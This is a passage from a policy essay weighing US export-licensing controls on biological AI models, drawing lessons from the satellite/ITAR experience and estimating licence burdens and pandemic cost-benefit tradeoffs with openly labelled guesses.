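Officials should check whether a controlled product is available abroad. William Reinsch gives the example of plastic film, which a German satellite maker could buy in Britain free of American controls. The problem persists, and *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82% of surveyed firms with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The figure comes from the US-China Business Council's survey of its members, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). Those firms want to sell to China, so an independent check would be more reliable. In biology, a simple test of availability could also be misleading. The Chinese government might have access to a Chinese company's secret model when a lone attacker does not,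 so releasing a similar American model could still add to the danger. Officials would have to ask who can get a model, as well as whether another country has one.

Some professors simplified their courses because they did not know what ITAR allowed them to teach. A written research exclusion that scientists can apply without a lawyer would prevent much of this overcompliance. Clear wording is especially useful now because *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. The objection is that open research can itself be dangerous in biology, and a broad exclusion would exempt the publication of a model that nobody could then recall. One answer is to separate access from publication. Foreign members of a research team could see whatever their American colleagues see, much as BIS let chip companies share newly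 controlled technology with Chinese employees in 2022. Funders could then set conditions on how both American and foreign researchers release the most dangerous results.

Companies in the 2007 survey blamed most of their lost sales on waiting, so deadlines matter. But BIS already has to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, and it can pause that period only in a few circumstances. The Center for Strategic and International Studies surveyed technology exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and only 22% reported average waits within the limit. Only 30% of the firms the US-China Business Council surveyed thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines.

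The National Academies committee suggested a stronger remedy, which was to approve an application automatically if officials missed the deadline. A dangerous export could then go ahead because an officer was overworked, and officers might refuse any application they had not finished reviewing. Automatic approval would be safer if it covered only named people at approved institutions in friendly countries.

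The satellite rule hampered sales to friendly countries. Even a sale to Britain needed a munitions licence, and the Canadian operator Telesat stopped buying American satellites. In a survey reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers export controls need to be reengineered to meet present moment* (2025), countries with defence procurement agreements with the United States called ITAR "particularly challenging". According to industry data cited by Transport Topics, licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. An exemption for Australia Group members would avoid most of this delay in biology. However, a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so they are only as safe as the least secure computer that holds them. The exemption could therefore require foreign laboratories to meet the same security standards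 as American ones.

### An illustrative estimate of the burden

Whether controls cover a narrow list or a whole category probably affects the burden more than any other choice. The following illustrative estimate assumes that the United States requires a licence before any foreign national or foreign institution can receive a biological AI model's weights or unpublished technical details. Nobody has proposed exactly this rule, and several of the numbers are guesses.

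| Assumption | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models worldwide | 1,131 in all, 28 rated "Red" or "Amber", 13 rated "Red" | RAND's counts |
| Share developed in the United States | 40% | Guess |
| People who need access to each model | 5 | Guess |
| Number of those on temporary visas | 3 | The 58% share among postdoctoral researchers |
| Foreign partner institutions per model | 1 | Guess |
| Licences per model | 4, one for each foreign team member and partner | No exemption for allies, research or published models |
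| Wait for each licence | 62 or 180 days | The BIS average for 2025, and a slow case from the CSIS survey |
| Timing | Everyone applies once, in the same year | Simplification, which also assumes that the extra work does not slow BIS down |

The calculation multiplies the number of American models by four licences, and then by the wait in weeks.

| | All models | "Red" and "Amber" | "Red" only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
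| American models | 452 | 11 | 5 |
| Licences | about 1,800 | 44 | 20 |
| Total weeks of waiting, at 62 days each | 16,000 | 390 | 180 |
| Total weeks of waiting, at 180 days each | 46,000 | 1,100 | 510 |

A team's applications would be processed at the same time, so a typical project would wait about nine weeks at the 2025 average, or 26 weeks in the slow case. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits above 180 days (about 26 weeks), and some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. But the slow case may be too pessimistic for biology. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and the survey reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing.

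A rule on all biological models would produce about 1,800 licences a year, equal to 6% of the 30,500 applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed in 2025. It would nearly double the number of deemed-export applications, adding about 1,350 to a total of roughly 1,500. That total is inferred from BIS figures for 2022, when six applications for Taiwanese nationals made up 0.4% of all deemed-export applications. The rule would also produce almost three times as many licences as the satellite and space items that moved to the Commerce list, for which BIS approved an average of 52 a month.

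BIS officially estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, so 1,800 forms would take about 900 hours. That figure excludes the weeks of waiting, which would make up nearly all of the burden, although a researcher who is waiting can usually do other work.

The totals scale with the guesses, so doubling the team size or the American share would roughly double them. The gap between the broad and narrow rules is more reliable. Even if the teams behind "Red" models were five times as large and had five times as many foreign partners, they would need about 100 licences, one-eighteenth as many as under the broad rule. The totals exclude abandoned projects and, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* notes, applications that firms never make because they expect a refusal.

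If published models were exempt, the narrow rule would cover almost nothing. At most five of the 13 "Red" tools are not open source. If 40% of those are American, the rule would cover two models and require eight licences. It would cost little, but most of the tools that worry RAND would remain free to download. A rule that stopped such tools from becoming public would have to apply before publication, and would then face the objections Fouchier raised in the Netherlands.

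### If the danger is a pandemic

Some people would say the comparison is misleading because the harms are so unequal. The satellite rule cost companies sales and kept some students off projects, while a missing control in biology could lead to millions of deaths. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the harm from open biological AI could match or exceed that of a general nuclear exchange. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that calls for protecting biological tools and datasets even though they contribute to medical advances.

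The lack of any measured security benefit is a serious criticism of the satellite rule, but it would be much weaker evidence against a control on dangerous biology. Suppose that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion and that a control costs $1 billion a year, which is more than space companies reported losing to ITAR annually. The control would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 10,000, a change too small for any audit or survey to detect.

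Even the National Academies committee, which wanted to abolish most controls that the United States imposed alone, saw a case for them in a very small number of research areas with a real risk of catastrophic terrorism. Complaints about lost sales and slow licences are not enough reason to reject a control on an unreleased model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

However, the size of the danger matters only to the extent that a control reduces it. If anyone can download a model, requiring a licence to send it abroad barely lowers the chance of an attack, and multiplying that small reduction by $10 trillion still gives very little. The argument therefore supports controls on capabilities that are not yet public much more strongly than it supports a rule covering every biological model.

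A broad control could also make natural pandemics worse, because biologists use the same models to design vaccines. Suppose that a natural pandemic of the same size has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and that the control slows vaccine research enough to make the pandemic 1% more costly. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, twice the benefit of cutting the chance of an attack by one in 10,000. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a control can do more harm than good even when the danger it addresses is very large. The National Academies committee similarly warned that restrictions on pathogen research could lead to the deaths of people whom doctors might otherwise save. It recommended that public health and research organisations keep access to the technologies they need.

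The scale of harm from a pandemic is also an argument for every other measure that might prevent one, including checks on DNA orders and tiered access to dangerous data, which would cover Americans as well as foreigners. To justify a new export control, its supporters would have to show that it lowers the risk more than devoting the same money and staff to such checks would.
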